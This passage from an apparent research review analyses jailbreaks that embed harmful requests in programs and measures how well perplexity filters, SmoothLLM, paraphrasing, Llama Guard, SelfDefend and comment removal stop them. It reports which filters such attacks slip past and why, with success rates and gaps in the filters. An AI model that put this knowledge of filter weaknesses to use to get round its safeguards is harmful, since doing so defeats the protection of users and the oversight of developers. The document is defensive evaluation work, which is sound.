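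The testers would then use new requests, both in the training templates and in templates that none of the copies had seen. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used a similar design, training its defence on five kinds of jailbreak and keeping back the one with the most distinctive structure for testing. For code, the training programs might store requests as strings and queues, and the test programs might use stacks.

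The table shows what we would expect from three things a model might have learned.

| Test input | To refuse the template | To recognize harm only in that template | To recognize harm in code generally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, training template | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmless request, training template | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| Harmful request, new template | Answers | Answers | Refuses |
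| Harmless request, new template | Answers | Answers | Answers |

Wang and colleagues' CodeAttack result and Liang and colleagues' fine-tuning test both belong in the first row, where all three possibilities predict the same outcome. The predictions differ in the other rows.

The results will probably be less clear-cut than the table, so it would help to measure how much of the improvement carries over:

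transfer = (drop in success rate on new templates) / (drop in success rate on training templates)

Suppose training reduces the success rate from 80% to 10% on the training templates and from 80% to 60% on new ones. The transfer is 20/70, or about 0.29, so most of the improvement is specific to the training templates. The copy trained on prose shows how much of the 20-point drop would have happened without any code in the training data.

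The harmless requests in new templates would also show whether the model can read those templates, so testers do not mistake a failure to understand the request for safe behavior. Some should contain alarming words, to test whether the model has learned to react to vocabulary. For ordinary programming, *PurpCode* (2025) offers a set of 589 short, harmless coding requests and uses an existing set of 750 that resemble requests for cyberattacks.

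The test would need more requests than most studies in this area have used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% at the usual 5% level, we would need about 385 requests per condition if the samples were independent:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 385

With 50 requests, the fall would have to be about 26 points. Giving every copy the same requests and comparing the answers one by one would usually reduce the number of requests needed. Several new templates would also be better than one, because a single template might resemble those used in training.

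If transfer to the new templates is poor, measuring activations on them would show what to do. If a probe trained on other programs can't detect the harm, the model probably needs more varied examples. If the probe detects the harm but the model answers anyway, more practice at recognition is unlikely to help much, and training would have to strengthen the refusal itself. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* takes this approach to a different problem, protecting code models from fine-tuning on harmful data. Its defence trains the model to sustain refusal throughout its answer. Compared with fine-tuning without a defence, it lowered the average attack success rate by 72 percentage points, with an over-refusal rate of 2.73% on XSTest.

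## Filters on the prompt and the output

Developers can make a model safer without retraining it by checking what goes into it and what comes out. *SoK* (2025), a survey of such checks, distinguishes between those that examine the prompt, the model's internal state and the response. Tests with harmful code-completion tasks have mostly used checks on the prompt or the response. Some of these filters stopped almost nothing, while one stopped most attempts. None of the tests ran the filters on harmless programs, so we don't know how much ordinary programming work an effective filter would block.

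### Filters designed for garbled text

Perplexity filters, paraphrasing and random perturbation work best against attacks that use an algorithm to find a string of characters, usually one that looks like gibberish, that makes a model comply with a harmful request.

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For n tokens,

log perplexity = −(1/n) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ]

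where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a perplexity of about 2.8. If the last probability were 0.0001, the perplexity would be 20. The filter rejects prompts above a chosen threshold. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, found that this caught about 99% or more of the garbled attacks on five models.

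A valid program is much easier to predict, since models learn from so much code. Liang and colleagues tested their adaptive code-completion method against a perplexity filter whose threshold was the average perplexity of AdvBench's harmful requests. This was stricter than Jain and colleagues' threshold, which was the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request. The method still succeeded 84–100% of the time.

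In paraphrasing, another model rewrites the prompt before the target model sees it. This is likely to break a garbled string, which depends on its exact characters, but not a question inside a program, because a good paraphrase preserves the question's meaning. If the program contains a request for steps to bake bread, the rewritten version will too.

Random perturbation changes a prompt's characters instead of rewording it. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes several copies of a prompt and alters each one by inserting random characters, swapping scattered characters for random ones, or replacing a run of consecutive characters. It then takes a majority vote on whether the model's answers look like successful attacks. Changing 10% of the characters in a garbled attack string could cut its success rate to below 1%.

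The vote strengthens whichever result is more likely. Let α be the probability that an altered copy fails to get a harmful answer. With five independent copies, the filter works if at least three fail:

P(filter works) = 10α³(1 − α)² + 5α⁴(1 − α) + α⁵

If α is the chance that a single altered copy stops the attack, the filter works 94% of the time when α is 0.8 and 6% of the time when α is 0.2. A model can usually understand "how to bake brxad" or a misspelt function name, so α is likely to be low for a program. The vote would then provide less protection than a single altered copy.

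### The 2024 tests on CodeAttack

Ren and colleagues tested these methods, apart from the perplexity filter, on the stack version of CodeAttack. They also used OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier that checks whether a response may be harmful. The table shows the attack success rates, which are consistent with tests on their reduced set of 50 requests.

| Filter | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-1106 | Claude-1 | Claude-2 | CodeLlama 70B |
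|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 86% | 84% | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI moderation | 82% | 86% | 82% | 84% | 78% |
| Paraphrasing | 84% | 84% | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| Random insertion | 82% | 34% | 84% | 86% | 82% |
| Random swap | 82% | 52% | 84% | 86% | 86% |
| Random patch | 82% | 40% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Moderation and paraphrasing lowered the rates by 0 to 12 points. With 50 requests, even the largest drop, from 86% to 74% on CodeLlama, could be due to chance (z ≈ 1.5).

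Random insertion reduced GPT-4-1106's rate from 86% to 34%, a drop far too large to be due to chance. Ren and colleagues attribute it to how SmoothLLM decides whether an attack has failed. SmoothLLM searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal", which GPT-4-1106 tended to include in its answers, even harmful ones. The random changes may therefore have contributed little. Ren and colleagues did not report searching the answers to unaltered prompts for the same phrases, which would have shown how much the changes contributed.

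The drop may also make the protection look stronger than it is. After the vote, SmoothLLM returns an answer from the majority. If most answers contain a warning phrase, the user could receive one that gives harmful steps while calling them illegal, and a phrase check would still count the attack as a failure.

A filter also cannot rely on models to add warnings. In *Automated Harmfulness Testing for Code Large Language Models* (2025), an average of 65.93% of responses to harmful coding requests contained harmful code without a warning, and 0.61% contained it with one. A filter that searched for warnings would have found fewer than 1% of the harmful responses.

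### Llama Guard and other classifiers

Llama Guard is a family of Meta models trained to classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. Liang and colleagues used it to check both the prompt and the response from their adaptive method. The table shows the success rates against Llama Guard, the perplexity filter, and SelfDefend, which has a second model examine the request.

| Model | No filter | Llama Guard | Perplexity filter | SelfDefend |
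|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 88% | 86% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 90% | 94% | 6% |
| GPT-5 chat | 96% | 82% | 94% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 84% | 96% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 90% | 84% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 76% | 100% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% | 92% | 92% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 88% | 94% | 6% |

Llama Guard lowered the average from 96% to 86% and made no difference on Claude Sonnet 4. Liang and colleagues do not say which version they used for this test, and the version matters. *SelfDefend* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions on ten kinds of jailbreak, none of which placed requests in programs. The original let through 66% of the prompts on average, the second version 41% and the third 26%. The third also blocked more ordinary prompts than the original, but only 1.4% compared with 0.4%.

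Even a recent classifier can be much better at detecting some kinds of harm than others. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of attempts to hijack an AI agent with hidden instructions. Its false-alarm rates were similar, at 9% and 10%. A classifier's score on conversational requests is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do on programs.

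The code format can make harm harder to detect. Ren and colleagues asked models to judge their own CodeAttack answers, first as code and then as text extracted from the code. GPT-3.5 flagged 40% of its answers as harmful when it saw the code and 84% when it saw the extracted text. For Claude 2, the figures were 68% and 84%. This suggests a filter would work better if it extracted the text from a program's strings and lists before classifying it.

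CodeLlama did the reverse, flagging 98% of its answers when they were written as code but only 6% when they were written as text. Ren and colleagues attribute the first figure to sensitive words in the code and the second to the model often declining to give a verdict. A filter that reacts to such words could also flag many harmless programs, and a test on harmful answers alone would not show this.

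Some filters check code, but for problems other than harmful text. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) found that the code-related checks in a widely available set of guardrails mostly matched patterns, such as a web address or certain database commands. These checks would not recognize a harmful essay stored in a list in the code.

Commercial services may include their own filters. *Code Red!* (2025), a study of harmful programming requests, reports that some Google models cut off a response and added that they could not help. OpenAI's service returned errors for some requests. A success rate measured through such a service can therefore reflect both the model and the service's filters.

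### Asking a second model to examine the request

SelfDefend sends each request to two models, or two copies of one model. The first answers as usual, but the system holds back its answer. The second has to identify any part of the request that violates safety policies, either directly or after summarizing the user's intention, depending on the version. If the second model finds nothing wrong, it replies "No" and the system releases the first model's answer. Otherwise the user receives a refusal that names the harmful part.

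SelfDefend reduced the adaptive method's success rate to 4–14% when GPT-4o was the second model. When GPT-4o also answered the request, the rate fell from 90% to 12%. GPT-4o evidently flagged most of these programs when asked to look for harm, although it completed them when asked to finish the code.

This fits the version of completion priority in which the task of completing code keeps a model from checking for harm. It also counts against the idea that GPT-4o cannot recognize harm in a program. But the instructions raise the possibility of a violation, which could make the model suspicious of any unusual program.

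The second model has to be capable enough for the job. Wang and colleagues tested the check against AutoDAN, an automated attack written in prose. Asking GPT-4 the direct question reduced the attack's success rate against GPT-4 from 19% to 1%. The same question to GPT-3.5 reduced the rate against GPT-3.5 only from 90% to 87%, but having GPT-3.5 summarize the intention first reduced it to 31%.

The check caused no extra delay for over 95% of ordinary prompts in three of the four setups tested. That would suit a completion tool, although the tool would still have to run a second model for every request.

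### Removing comments

Liang and colleagues used simple text patterns to remove comments (notes in a program that the computer ignores) and docstrings (descriptions attached to functions) from prompts before sending them to three models. The success rate of the 2024 CodeAttack template fell from 36% to 8% on GPT-4o, from 62% to 2% on Llama 3.1 70B and from 44% to 0% on Llama 3.3 70B. The adaptive method's rate fell from 90–98% to 20–26%.

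These are large reductions for such a simple filter, but they do not show that the models recognized more harm. Comments can explain what the missing parts of a program are for. Without the comments, a model might leave the bread recipe blank or write something unrelated, and a harmful request could fail for the same reason.

Programmers also use comments to tell a completion tool what they want. HumanEval, the programming test, describes each missing function in a docstring, so this filter would delete the task. Liang and colleagues did not report the filter's effect on ordinary programming. Another filter could classify comments and remove only the harmful ones.

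### Checking the response as well as the prompt

A prompt can look harmless even when the response looks harmful. Wu and colleagues ran prompts from their programming tasks through four checks: OpenAI's moderation tool, Meta's Prompt-Guard, a GPT-4o classifier and SmoothLLM. None of them stopped any of the prompts. The GPT-4o classifier had to decide whether each prompt was a jailbreak attempt, and these prompts looked like ordinary work. SelfDefend's success with GPT-4o therefore does not mean that every check by a strong model will work.

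The classifier Qwen3Guard flagged an average of 94.4% of the responses. This is much better than the 2024 result for OpenAI's moderation tool, but the tests also differed in other ways. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen3Guard the original harmful request alongside each response, whereas a deployed filter might not have the request in plain form. They also did not report how often Qwen3Guard flagged harmless responses to similar tasks.

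A filter that checks responses can detect harmful text only after the model has written at least some of it. For coding agents, the filter also has to examine the files they write, since an agent may use its final message only to report that the task is finished.

A reminder in the system prompt to check for harm was less reliable. It reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate to 23% when the model received everything in one prompt, but the other three models' rates were still 79–93%. When Claude worked as an agent, its rate with the reminder was 92%.

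### False alarms in ordinary programming

Most available measurements of false alarms used ordinary prose. Jain and colleagues tested perplexity filters on AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions. The filters flagged an average of 6% of prompts when they examined the whole prompt and 9% when they examined short sections. Wang and colleagues, using a different model and threshold, flagged only 0.6%. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) predicted few false alarms because legitimate prompts are rarely improbable. That may hold for most code, but a language model can assign low probabilities to error logs, passwords and long identifiers.

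Perturbation is less suited to code. Changing 10% of a 1,000-character program means changing 100 characters, and one wrong digit or bracket can break it. Robey and colleagues acknowledge a small but non-negligible loss of performance on four language benchmarks. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes the trade-off as unfavourable and proposes changes that preserve meaning instead. Even those changes could break code, for example by renaming a function that other files use. Paraphrasing carries a similar risk, and Jain and colleagues limited each paraphrase to 100 tokens, which is too few for many programs.

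In Wang and colleagues' tests on 805 AlpacaEval prompts, SelfDefend lowered GPT-4's answer rate only slightly, from 97.3% to 94.6% with the direct question and to 97.0% with the intention summary. Wang and colleagues reported no separate figures for programming, and Liang and colleagues did not test SelfDefend on harmless code.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, a similar classifier from Google, on medical queries. Each blocked more than 98% of the harmful queries, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma.

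Even a low false-alarm rate can affect many programmers, because most requests are harmless. Suppose that one programming request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 98% of those and wrongly flags 1.3% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it would flag 98 harmful ones and about 1,300 harmless ones. A filter with the rates Llama Guard 3 showed on curated violations, 85% detection and 9% false alarms, would flag 85 harmful requests and about 9,000 harmless ones. A developer might accept such a filter if it only triggered a closer check, but not if it blocked every request it flagged.
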